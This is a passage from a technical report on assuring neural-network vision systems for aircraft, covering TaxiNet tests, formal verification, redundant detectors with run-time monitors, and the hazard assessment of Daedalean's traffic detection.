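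*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, in the X-Plane flight simulator. The researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimates, the system met the requirement every time, so all those failures came from the network.

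Light caused many of TaxiNet's failures. The system worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the picture was dim. It also did badly on clear afternoons, despite the bright light. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Separately, the aircraft veered off completely where another runway crossed the test runway and obscured its markings.

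He, Yu and colleagues from NASA and Boeing found a similar effect of shadow in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*. They tested a centre-line tracker whose network was trained on images taken at 9 am. Its success rate stayed high until about 1 pm, then dropped sharply when the wing's shadow fell on the runway. A developer who tested only in the morning would have missed the drop.

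They also simulated camera faults. Some combinations of wrong brightness and low contrast made the aircraft leave the runway, usually to the left. The boundary between safe and unsafe settings was irregular, so testing each setting separately would not have been enough. To represent dirt or an insect on the lens, they placed a black square, ten pixels wide, in different parts of the image. The square had little effect in most positions, but greatly reduced performance when it was near the horizon or the front wheel. A sign detector is probably also sensitive to dirt near the horizon, because distant signs appear there and are small enough for a spot of dirt to hide.

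Vision systems can fail in conditions an engineer would not expect. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a starting position from which TaxiNet succeeded in the morning but failed at night. The cause was a runway marking that was too visible, and the network's error fell when the researchers dimmed it. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), TaxiNet performed better at night overall, and well-lit markings again caused failures.

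Most research on partial occlusion comes from outside aviation. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) criticises the common assumption that a detector is equally likely to find every object, because the probability depends on how much of the object is visible and on other objects in the scene. At an airport, a queue of aircraft could hide the same sign from several crews in succession.

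### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce rare conditions safely and in large numbers. At 1.2 seconds each, 1.5 million AEBS approaches amount to only 500 hours of simulated taxiing. However, it is difficult to show that the results also apply to real airports.

A small set of ordinary runs is not enough to show that a system is safe. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports 400 simulated taxi runs in four cloud conditions between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft always ended within about one metre of the centre line. The researchers did not take this as proof of correct behaviour, because real taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and paint spots. Even for the conditions tested, 400 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.75%.

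Developers can find failures faster by concentrating on difficult cases. Fremont and colleagues used a search method that adjusted the test conditions towards those in which the retrained TaxiNet had failed. After about 1,200 runs, it placed 79% of its tests in the part of the runway around the intersection. Because such a search deliberately overrepresents bad conditions, engineers have to weight its results by how often each condition occurs in service to get a failure rate.

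Those weights are assumptions. For an airborne runway detector, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) assumed that approach angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that the aircraft is more likely to need a detection near the runway. An AEBS developer would need similar distributions for the sun, the weather, the state of the lens and the position of the sign.

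Simulation also helps developers correct a network, but correcting one failure can make others worse. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a wider range of simulated conditions, which raised its success rate from 55% to 82%. A version that learnt from more images of the intersection and the start of the runway reached 86%, though it did worse on the rest of the runway. When they instead continued training the 82% version with added intersection images, its success rate fell to 73%. Developers therefore have to repeat the whole test after any retraining.

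Simulated images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect a network's performance. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained only on simulated images usually perform worse on real ones. The study had only a small set of real runway images, and it used night as its test case because real night images are scarce. Tests in simulation can mislead for the same reason, since a detector may pass on clean artificial images and then miss a worn sign under a real floodlight.

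*LARD* (2023) describes a runway dataset that tests separately whether a network can handle new runways and whether it can handle real images after training on simulated ones. The first test uses simulated images of runways that were not in the training data, and the second uses real video of runways that the network was trained on only in simulation. A single score would mix the two results. An AEBS developer could test sign detection in the same way. The developer could also record some real approaches and recreate them in the simulator, to check whether the detector misses the same images in both. If it does not, even a million simulated successes are weak evidence of how it will perform in service.

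### Airbus's runway object classifier

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no image within a defined set changes a network's answer, rather than checking particular images as a test does. Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, applied this method to a prototype network that classifies objects seen during taxi as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

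The network receives a small greyscale picture, 32 by 32 pixels, cut from a larger image and centred on the object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%. The researchers then examined only the correct ones, with three kinds of change:

- **Noise:** every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a fixed amount, independently of the others.
- **Brightness:** all pixels become lighter or darker by the same amount.
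- **Contrast:** the difference between each pixel and a fixed average value grows or shrinks by the same factor.

For each image and size of change, the team used a verification program called Marabou to check whether the network would classify any permitted version of the image differently. Marabou either finds such a version, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. For brightness and contrast, they added a layer at the front of the network that makes the change, so Marabou only had to vary one number.

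A simple rule removed about 60% of the queries. If a network withstands a large change, it also withstands every smaller change of the same kind, and if it fails under a small change, it also fails for any larger range that includes that change. The time limits were still 6.25 hours for one query and 80 hours for one image. The noise and brightness results cover 1,097 images, because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time.

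The table gives the main results, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Images proved safe | Images with a counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to ±0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (98%) | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to ±0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to ±10% | 1,103 of 1,145 (96%) | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to ±90% | 241 of 1,145 (21%) | 901 | 3 |
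| Noise, up to ±0.05 | 235 of 1,097 (21%) | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to ±0.1 | 14 of 1,097 (1%) | 829 | 254 |

The network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The authors find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce some camera noise, while outdoor light is hard to predict. It is also reassuring for a system with detection confirmation, because random sensor noise changes from image to image, so the misses it causes are more likely to be scattered. Wrong brightness usually lasts for the whole approach and could cause all twelve misses.

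The noise results also make the detector look worse than it would under ordinary noise. A counterexample shows that at least one permitted noise pattern is harmful, but not how likely a camera is to produce it. Half the images were unresolved at ±0.05, so the true share of safe images at that level could be between 21% and 70%.

A proof for one image does not cover the next image in the sequence, in which the object is larger and in a slightly different place. It also does not cover an unfamiliar object, a shadow across part of the picture, or a spot of dirt that turns a few pixels black. The analysis excludes the 197 images that the network had already misclassified. With those images included, the network was both correct and provably stable under the smallest brightness change for about 80% of the test set.

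The study also does not show that a network can find an object in a full camera image, because each test image was already centred on one. The first runway sign classifier's images were already too small for distant signs, and the images in this study have only a sixteenth as many pixels. Elboher and colleagues call limited scalability a significant challenge and plan to try larger networks with higher-resolution images.

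## Redundant networks and run-time checks

Neither testing nor formal verification fully covers what a network has learnt, so engineers can also add equipment that checks the network during operation. Dmitriev and colleagues did this in 2023, upgrading the runway sign classifier from assurance level D to level C by adding a second network. A second network can prevent false alerts, but in their arrangement it would make the AEBS miss more signs.

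### Two networks and a monitor

The original classifier used YOLOv2, a small, fast network that finds and classifies objects in one stage. The second network, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies what is in them. The two run in parallel, and the developers deliberately made them different.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, one stage | Faster R-CNN, two stages |
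| Layers that extract image features | 19 | 50 |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Developers | One person or group | Different people |

The requirements also call for different electronic hardware and for different people to verify each network. The study does not cover flight hardware, so the hardware difference is only a requirement so far.

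A safety monitor compares the sign class that each network predicts and the position of the box it draws around the sign. If these match, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs to meet only level D, although the whole system has to meet level C. EASA would probably not accept this reduction at present.

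The monitor measures how well two boxes match by their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The monitor accepts scores of 0.32 or more, which is fairly loose, since two equal boxes still pass when one is shifted sideways by half its width. This matters little for the AEBS, which only has to detect that a sign is present. Small signs also need some tolerance, because a shift of three pixels both horizontally and vertically lowers the score to 0.32 for a ten-pixel box but only to 0.68 for a 30-pixel box.

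The developers chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They fitted a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, to the scores from their FlightGear test images. They report a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but with that mean the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.66 × 0.34), or about 0.47. The distribution's published parameters (5.88 and 3.01) give a standard deviation of 0.15. They also imply that only about 2% of scores fall below 0.32, so the threshold meets the target and the mistake probably has no practical effect.

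It is less clear what the 95% includes. If one network finds a sign and the other does not, the overlap score should be zero, yet the fitted distribution has almost no probability near zero. The developers probably fitted the distribution only to images in which both networks found the sign, which would leave out the most important kind of disagreement. The images also show signs from at most 16 metres away. At 85 metres the boxes would be much smaller, and more of them would fail to match.

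### Can redundancy replace traceability and coverage?

To support the claim of level C, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 software objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They count 14 as met directly, four as met by testing the network model instead of the final executable code, and five as justified by the architecture. In their detailed table, however, they use the architecture to justify only four of those five. The other concerns how parts of the software exchange data and control, and they write that ordinary methods would work for it but that they did not apply them.

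The four objectives that do rely on the architecture are:

- identifying derived requirements, which do not follow from a higher-level requirement, and passing them to the safety assessment
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- showing that tests cover all the low-level requirements
- showing that tests execute every statement in the code

All four help developers find unintended behaviour before an aircraft enters service. A line of code that serves no requirement, or that no test has executed, might do something nobody wanted. Looking for such lines works poorly for a network, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements, and a few images can execute all of its code without testing most of what it has learnt.

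Redundancy limits the effect of unintended behaviour but does not find it. If one network has learnt to mistake a red panel for a No Entry sign and the other has not, the monitor blocks the error. This is a reasonable substitute for finding the behaviour where the main danger is a wrong output and the two networks seldom make the same mistake. It does not help with a missed sign, because the monitor can't supply a detection that one network failed to make. For the AEBS, the architecture would therefore leave a gap in the evidence about missing alerts. An authority would at least want to know how often both networks are wrong about the same sign, which the study does not report.

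### What agreement costs

Suppose the AEBS had two detectors, each of which missed 10% of sign images independently of the other. If both had to find the sign, the system would detect it in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of images, so the miss probability per image would rise from 0.1 to 0.19. With six detections needed out of twelve, the binomial formula gives about 2.9 × 10⁻³ failures per sign, which is 14 times the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the monitor also rejected 5% of joint detections because the boxes did not match, the failure rate would be about 9 × 10⁻³ per sign, or 45 times the budget.

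The opposite rule accepts a detection from either network. An image then counts as a miss only if both networks miss the sign, but the system also accepts false positives from either one. The table compares the rules, and its last column uses the earlier limit of one false confirmation in 2,500 flights.

| Rule | Miss probability per image, detectors at 0.1 | Failures per sign | Permitted miss probability of each detector | Permitted false positive probability of each detector |
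|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.124 | 0.021 |
| Both must detect | 0.19 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.064 | 0.14 |
| Either is enough | 0.01 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.35 | 0.011 |

Requiring networks to agree makes the system miss more signs, but a designer can offset much of this by changing the confirmation rule. Independent networks would seldom produce the same false positive, so the system could confirm a sign after four joint detections instead of six. That would reduce failures to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, well below the allowed rate. Even with this rule, each network would be allowed to report a false sign in 6% of images, about three times the limit for a single detector.

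Alternatively, each network could confirm the sign over its own twelve images, with the system giving an alert only if both confirmed it. This would fail at about one sign in 10,000, or half the budget. It is much better than comparing the networks image by image, because an isolated miss by one network no longer cancels the other's detection. However, all these figures assume independence between the networks as well as between images.

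### Telling the crew that the function is unavailable

A system can alert the crew when two networks disagree. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a voter that combines two different networks and outputs either "positive" or "undecided". An AEBS could show a cockpit message for an undecided result, so that the crew knew the function was lost and relied on their own eyes. Without the message, a missed sign would look like normal operation. If two independent detectors each miss a sign with probability 0.1, they disagree in 18% of sign images and both miss the sign in only 1%, so the message could cover most misses.

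The two networks start to disagree when the sign comes into range, and the system then has only about 1.2 seconds before it must alert the crew. A message about availability would be a vague warning that the crew would first have to interpret. It could also appear far too often. If each network reports a false sign in 2% of images, the two disagree about 470 times in a 20-minute taxi. The system could wait to see whether a disagreement persists, but that uses up the available time.

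Such messages work better for lasting problems. A failed computer or a dirty lens on one of two cameras could trigger a message early in the taxi, before the aircraft reaches a sign. The crew could then operate the aircraft as if it had no AEBS.

### Different networks, similar mistakes

Software engineers have long known that independently developed programs can still share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities independently wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also cites work identifying gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important source of shared faults.

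The two sign networks have a similar weakness. Their training images come from different simulators but follow the same data requirements, so a condition missing from those requirements is likely to be missing from both sets. The system description also mentions only one camera, so glare or dirt would affect both networks at once. Delseny and colleagues warn that dissimilarity between learnt components is difficult to ensure and their independence difficult to demonstrate.

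*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation between networks' errors on small image-classification tasks. Even networks with different training data, architectures and starting weights had a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to match independent systems.

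Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used images from a driving simulator. Of two detectors, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, at least one was right in 90% of cases and both were right in 73%, so both were wrong in nearly 10%. These figures count false detections as well as missed objects as errors. By a rough calculation from them, independent errors would have coincided in at most 3.4% of cases, and the correlation between the two detectors' errors was about 0.4.

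Two versions of YOLO were both wrong in about 16% of cases, whereas FCOS and SSD, which differ more in design, were both wrong in only 7%. With one network and a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, both results were wrong in about 15% of cases, so in this test adding a network of a different design helped more than adding a slightly different viewpoint. A second camera could still protect the AEBS against a dirty lens, though the test did not examine this.

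Nagao and Machida also found that the voting rule affected average precision, a common overall score for detectors. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.52. Adding RT-DETR and accepting a detection from either network raised the score to 0.58, while requiring both to agree left it at 0.52.

Even a small correlation between the channels' failures matters in a safety assessment. Suppose each of two AEBS channels fails to confirm 1% of signs and a confirmation from either is enough. The budget allows both to fail at two signs in 10,000, so the second channel may miss at most one in 50 of the signs that the first one misses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01. At a correlation of 0.4, both would fail at about four signs in 1,000, or 20 times the budget. The measured correlations come from other tasks and from single images, but they are so far above 0.01 that an applicant could not simply assume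 independence.

Independence would also make testing much easier. If n independent channels all have to fail before the system does, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate the number of tests for each channel as

N ≈ ln(n/α) / q^(1/n)

where q is the permitted failure probability of the system and α is the accepted chance of a misleading result. With two channels, q = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.05, each AEBS channel would need only about 260 approaches without a failure, compared with 15,000 for the whole system. But a developer would first have to show that the channels rarely fail at the same sign. Showing this directly takes about 15,000 approaches again.

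### A railway system with six channels

A railway study shows how much assuming independence can improve the result of a safety calculation. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a design for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. The design has three modules, each with two channels, one using a neural network and the other preferably using conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. If the three modules do not agree, the train brakes.

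The calculation has four steps:

1. Each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04.
2. Both channels in a module miss it with a probability of 0.04², or 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
4. The train meets an obstacle, or its cameras deliver degraded images, twice a day on average, which gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour.

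The design appears to be almost 300 times better than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires. At two encounters a day, that rate allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle only once in about 830,000 encounters. But all six cameras might miss a dark object on an unlit track much more often than that, and multiplying the individual miss probabilities would not reveal it.

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that the channels' independence needs evidence. They assume that the sensors will detect fog, snow or sand and stop the train. For other conditions, they propose finding out which pixels each channel relied on and testing whether the two sets are statistically related. They report no results from this test, and it would be weak evidence of independence because two channels can rely on different parts of an obstacle and still both miss it if it is small or poorly lit. Counting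 how often both channels fail on the same images would be a more direct test.

The analysis also leaves out false alarms. A false detection in any one of the six channels makes its module's output differ from that of the other two, and the train brakes. If each channel independently gave a false alarm on 1% of journeys, about 6% of journeys would include an unnecessary stop. That may be acceptable for a slow freight train, which is usually safe once it has stopped. The AEBS alert has no such safe state, because the crew gets no warning if it stays silent and learns to ignore it if it sounds whenever detection is uncertain.

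Existing railway rules would not allow the argument either, because the standard EN 50129 gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. The researchers therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that lets an assessment include errors left by imperfect training.

### Recognising images the network may get wrong

A network produces an answer for every image, including one unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is a run-time check for such images. One common method records the network's internal activity for the training images, then measures how far the activity for a new image is from the nearest recorded examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system flags the image as unfamiliar. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more images that the object detector handles well.

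A detector can miss a person even in a familiar scene if the person is too small or too well hidden, so a check that flags unfamiliar images may not catch the error. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether three such checks, known as out-of-distribution methods, could identify ordinary photographs in which a YOLOv8 detector had missed a person. The methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. The photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so they were not especially unfamiliar.

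The researchers' own method scored 92.9%. They trained it on images labelled by whether the detector had found everyone or missed someone. It compares the detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning of failure. With a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the share of people found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. In images with rain, snow or fog, when a taxiing crew might most want the method's help, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

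The AEBS's response to a flagged image matters as much as the method's accuracy. If it discarded 5% of good detections because of false alarms, its miss probability per image would rise from 0.1 to 0.145. Failures would increase to about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or 2.7 times the budget. If it told the crew about every flagged image, a 5% false alarm rate would produce 600 messages in a 20-minute taxi. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge for this kind of monitoring.

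Averaging the result over a minute or so would be more useful. A steady rise in flagged images could indicate a dirty lens or weather outside the operational design domain, and the system could then report itself unavailable before the aircraft reached a sign. Averaging would also reduce the computing load, since the check would not need to run on every image. The method requires running a second large network, and its developers have not yet studied the delay this causes.

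### Run-time assurance

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes a more general way to contain a function that is too complex to assure fully. A simple monitor checks whether the aircraft or the function's output stays within fixed limits. If not, a switch hands over to a simpler recovery function that developers can assure by established methods. Developers must apply the level of rigour appropriate to the hazard to the monitor, switch and recovery function, but can apply less to the complex function. The limits must leave enough time for the recovery to work. Dmitriev and colleagues list this approach, along with out-of-distribution detection, as future work.

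The pattern suits automatic braking well. An interlock that blocks AEBS braking above 40 knots is already a simple example, in which the monitor checks the speed and the recovery leaves the brakes to the pilot. Engineers can test both parts thoroughly without knowing anything about the network.

A monitor can also check whether detections are plausible. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe such checks for a network that finds runways during a landing approach. The system examines the network's confidence, whether the runway's corners form a consistent shape, and whether the estimated position suddenly jumps. It also compares the result with radio landing guidance and satellite navigation. An AEBS could similarly check that a sign grows at the rate the aircraft's speed implies and stays in one place on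 the ground. These checks would reject a red panel on a moving truck, but not a stationary panel of about the right size.

Durand and colleagues also suggest limiting when the network operates. In their example, early results did not meet the limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, so an applicant could switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performed better. The AEBS needs its full detection range, so it cannot be limited to short distances in this way. It could switch itself off in fog or darkness, provided that the crew knew it was off.

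None of these checks can reveal a sign that the camera system missed, since there is no detection to examine. A recovery function for the alert would need another source of information, such as satellite position and a stored map of one-way taxiways. A map and a camera have different weaknesses, so they should share fewer errors than two networks processing the same image. But the map covers only restrictions that someone has entered in it, so the camera and the crew would still be the only sources of information about a temporary No Entry sign.

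## Detecting other aircraft and obstacles

Unlike No Entry signs, which follow a standard design and stay in one place, aircraft, vehicles and people vary in shape and colour, look different from each side, and move. A developer can gather images of the common variants of a sign, but cannot list everything that might appear in the sky or on a taxiway. The system also has to report more, because the AEBS only needs to detect that a sign is present, whereas a crew avoiding another aircraft needs to know where it is and how soon the two aircraft will meet.

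*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) assesses a camera system that detects other aircraft in flight. Staff from EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss company developing the system, wrote the paper.

### Camera-based traffic detection

Conventional collision avoidance equipment, such as the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), relies on signals from the other aircraft's transponder, so it cannot detect a glider without one. Daedalean's system uses a camera to detect aeroplanes, helicopters and drones, and supplements the existing equipment. Cima and colleagues consider using it to advise a pilot or to provide input to an autonomous flight control system. Both uses are limited to daytime, good visibility and heights of at least 300 feet above the ground. They also exclude the first hour after sunrise and the last hour before sunset,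 which avoids some of the low sun that caused trouble for the taxiing systems.

The system works in five steps:

1. The camera takes a 12-megapixel picture, 4,290 by 2,800 pixels.
2. Conventional software masks any part of the picture that shows the system's own aircraft, standardises the colours and cuts the picture into squares of 512 by 512 pixels.
3. The network examines each square, draws a box around each object it finds, and gives a category and a confidence value.
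4. A tracker, also conventional software, links boxes from successive pictures into tracks, ideally one for each aircraft.
5. The system sends out its tracks at a fixed rate, for example once a second. Each track includes the object's category, size, relative position and time to collision, with uncertainties.

Another onboard system merges these tracks with the TCAS data and shows both to the pilot with different symbols. A small picture of the detected aircraft helps the pilot confirm that it is real. The pilot has no such check for an aircraft the network has missed, and Cima and colleagues acknowledge that a missed target may be the more critical error.

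### Distance and closing speed

The required view is 66 degrees high. If one picture covers that height, an object W metres wide at a distance of R metres is about 2,160 × W/R pixels wide near the centre. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is therefore about 12 pixels wide at two kilometres. Most of that width is thin wing, and the fuselage covers only about one pixel. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies a single pixel. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, Daedalean's networks can identify objects from a few pixels but perform worse as visibility falls.

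An object's width in pixels gives its distance only if its actual size is known. A one-metre drone 180 metres away and an airliner with a 34-metre wingspan about six kilometres away both appear 12 pixels wide. A system that estimates distance from apparent size will therefore get the distance wrong if it misclassifies the object.

Time to collision is easier in principle, because it depends only on how fast the image grows. If an object approaching at constant speed is s₁ pixels wide in one picture and s₂ pixels wide in another taken Δt seconds later, the time left is

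s₁ · Δt / (s₂ − s₁)

Suppose two light aircraft fly straight at each other at 100 knots each. They close at 103 metres per second, so at two kilometres apart they are 19.4 seconds from collision. In the first second, the image grows by only 0.64 pixels. If the growth measured from the network's boxes is half a pixel too large, the formula gives about 10 seconds instead of 18, and if it is half a pixel too small, the formula gives about 80. Over five seconds, the same error gives an estimate between 13 and 16 seconds, which is much more useful, but by then the aircraft are 500 metres closer.

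Guidance for pilots commonly allows 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and turn away. That leaves 6.9 seconds for the system to detect the aircraft and give the alert. An aircraft on a steady collision course also stays at almost the same point in the picture, so the system cannot rely on sideways movement to detect it.

### From missed images to a missed aircraft

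A new detection starts a tentative track, which the tracker reports only after further matching detections confirm it. If the network misses the aircraft in some images, the tracker can extrapolate the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. The tracker deletes the track when detections stop.

The AEBS has to confirm a sign within a single set of twelve images, whereas a tracker can confirm an aircraft at any time while it remains in view. Missed detections may therefore delay the alert rather than prevent it. The network must then detect the aircraft well enough for the tracker to confirm it while the pilot can still avoid it.

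The table gives the probability that a tracker has not confirmed an aircraft after a given number of images. It assumes that the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm an aircraft, and that misses are independent. The head-on case allows about seven images at one image a second, and about 69 at ten a second.

| Miss probability per image | After 7 images | After 12 images | After 69 images |
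|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.15% | Negligible |
| 0.3 | 28% | 9% | 0.00002% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 42% | 0.35% |

With twelve images and a miss probability of 0.1, this rule fails about 30 times as often as the AEBS rule of six detections in twelve, because scattered misses interrupt the run of consecutive detections it requires. With 69 images, even a network that misses half of them nearly always satisfies the rule.

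The last column is also the least realistic, because misses cluster here as they do for signs. Cima and colleagues expect runs of errors where training data were scarce or the task is harder. An aircraft that stays at one point in the picture may have the same dark hillside behind it throughout, and if the hillside prevents detection, extra images do not help.

Tracking also introduces errors that tests on single images cannot reveal. If the tracker extrapolates for five seconds in the head-on case, it assumes that neither aircraft has turned while they close by more than 500 metres. If it deletes tracks sooner, it may drop a real aircraft during a run of missed detections. It might also merge two aircraft flying close together into a single track, even though the network detected both.

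The clearest benefit of a tracker is that it removes false positives. Each picture contains 54 squares, so at one picture a second the network examines about 194,000 squares an hour. If it reported a false aircraft in one square out of 10,000, a single camera would produce about 19 false positives an hour. The tracker would discard nearly all the scattered ones, but probably not those that persist from picture to picture. For example, Cima and colleagues report that the network consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters.

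### What a confidence value is worth

A tracker can give more weight to confident detections, but only if the confidence values are calibrated. For a calibrated network, about 70% of detections with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Modern networks are often poorly calibrated, so developers may have to rescale the values after training.

Suppose the network gives three detections a confidence of 0.9 each. A tracker that treats them as independent calculates a 0.1% chance that all three are false. If detections at that confidence are correct only 60% of the time, the chance is 6.4%, even if they are independent. If their errors can share a cause, such as one oddly shaped cloud, the chance could be as high as 40%.

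Cima and colleagues separate uncertainty due to noise or missing detail in the image from uncertainty due to gaps in what the network has learnt. A network can learn to estimate the noise, but its estimate is unreliable for images unlike its training data. Because common tracking filters assume that errors average zero and are unrelated from one image to the next, Cima and colleagues want developers to correct or contain systematic errors in particular conditions.

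For confidentiality, the public version of their report omits the analysis of the tracker, the fault tree and the assurance levels, so outsiders cannot check how the network's error rate translates into a rate of missed aircraft. According to a marketing page on SourceHere, the helicopter version can track up to 36 objects at once and has had more than 1,200 hours of flight testing. Neither figure is a detection rate. Even 1,200 hours without a dangerous error would show, with 95% confidence, only that such errors occur less than once in 400 hours.

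### Failure conditions

The published hazard assessment is complete enough to compare with the AEBS's. In the table, a threat is another aircraft on a collision course, and the host system is the part of an autonomous aircraft that receives the traffic data.

| Failure condition | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost, crew or host system informed | Minor | Minor without a threat, hazardous with one |
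| Function lost unnoticed, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Function lost unnoticed, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic information, error noticed | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong traffic information, unnoticed | Major without a threat, hazardous with one | Catastrophic |
| System still running below 300 feet | Major | Not listed |
| Traffic data missing or wrong on the display | Major | Not listed |
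| Picture of the target missing or wrong | Minor | Not listed |

An unnoticed loss of function is minor for the AEBS alert but major or hazardous for in-flight detection, although both assessments assume that the crew keeps looking out. A No Entry sign stands in a predictable place, and a taxiing aircraft can stop. In flight, a pilot may not see a small aircraft until very late, and Cima and colleagues assume that no air traffic controller will notice the conflict.

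No row covers the case where the system misses one aircraft while tracking others correctly. This case fits best under wrong information that nobody notices, because the equipment is working and the display looks normal. Pai draws the same distinction for missed signs, but the consequences are more serious here. The condition is hazardous when a threat is present.

False detections are more serious in the autonomous version than with a pilot, because the flight control system could respond to a falsely detected aircraft by pitching down close to the ground. Misleading detection is therefore catastrophic in that version. If the system runs below 300 feet, vehicles and aircraft on the ground could trigger alerts during take-off or landing, which is a problem even for a pilot.

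How reliable these ratings require the network to be depends on whether the assessor gives credit for the rarity of threats. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft meets an undetected threat once in 10,000 flight hours. If the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour applies to the failure and the threat together, the advisory system may miss one threatening aircraft in 1,000. The catastrophic limit would allow the autonomous version to miss one in 100,000. Without credit for the rarity of threats, the advisory system could fail only once in ten million flight hours.

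Run-time assurance is of limited help because, as Cima and colleagues argue, a monitor able to recognise missed traffic would have to do the same difficult task as the network. They want the network, the tracker and the check for unfamiliar images to be assigned a high assurance level together, and they would not lower that level if a monitor and fallback of the kind described in ASTM F3269 were added.

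### Certification status and ownership

Daedalean has developed two versions of the product, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Its partner Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer, applied to the FAA in December 2021 for approval to fit PilotEye to existing aircraft, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. EASA is reviewing PilotEye at the same time as the FAA. AIN (2025) reported that the two agencies had completed two of four audits by June 2025 and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. AOPA gave the same count and reported that the third audit was due to begin that summer. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA's first AI approvals to cover runway overrun alerting before traffic detection.

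AIN gives the target assurance level as C, which normally corresponds to a major failure condition, but the 2024 assessment includes hazardous conditions, which are more severe. This difference may be because PilotEye is intended for lighter aircraft, which have less strict limits, or because the certified function is narrower than the one assessed. It is hard to tell without the confidential part of the report.

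Destinus, a European defence manufacturer, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) promises continued work on civil aviation but gives more space to missiles, interceptors and navigation for contested airspace. It also calls Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming a certificate. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced one, so PilotEye is best regarded as uncertified. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* described Destinus as a missile and drone developer that had just bought a radar software company. Radar could help where cameras cannot see, but the purchase may be unrelated to civil traffic detection.

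### Obstacles on taxiways

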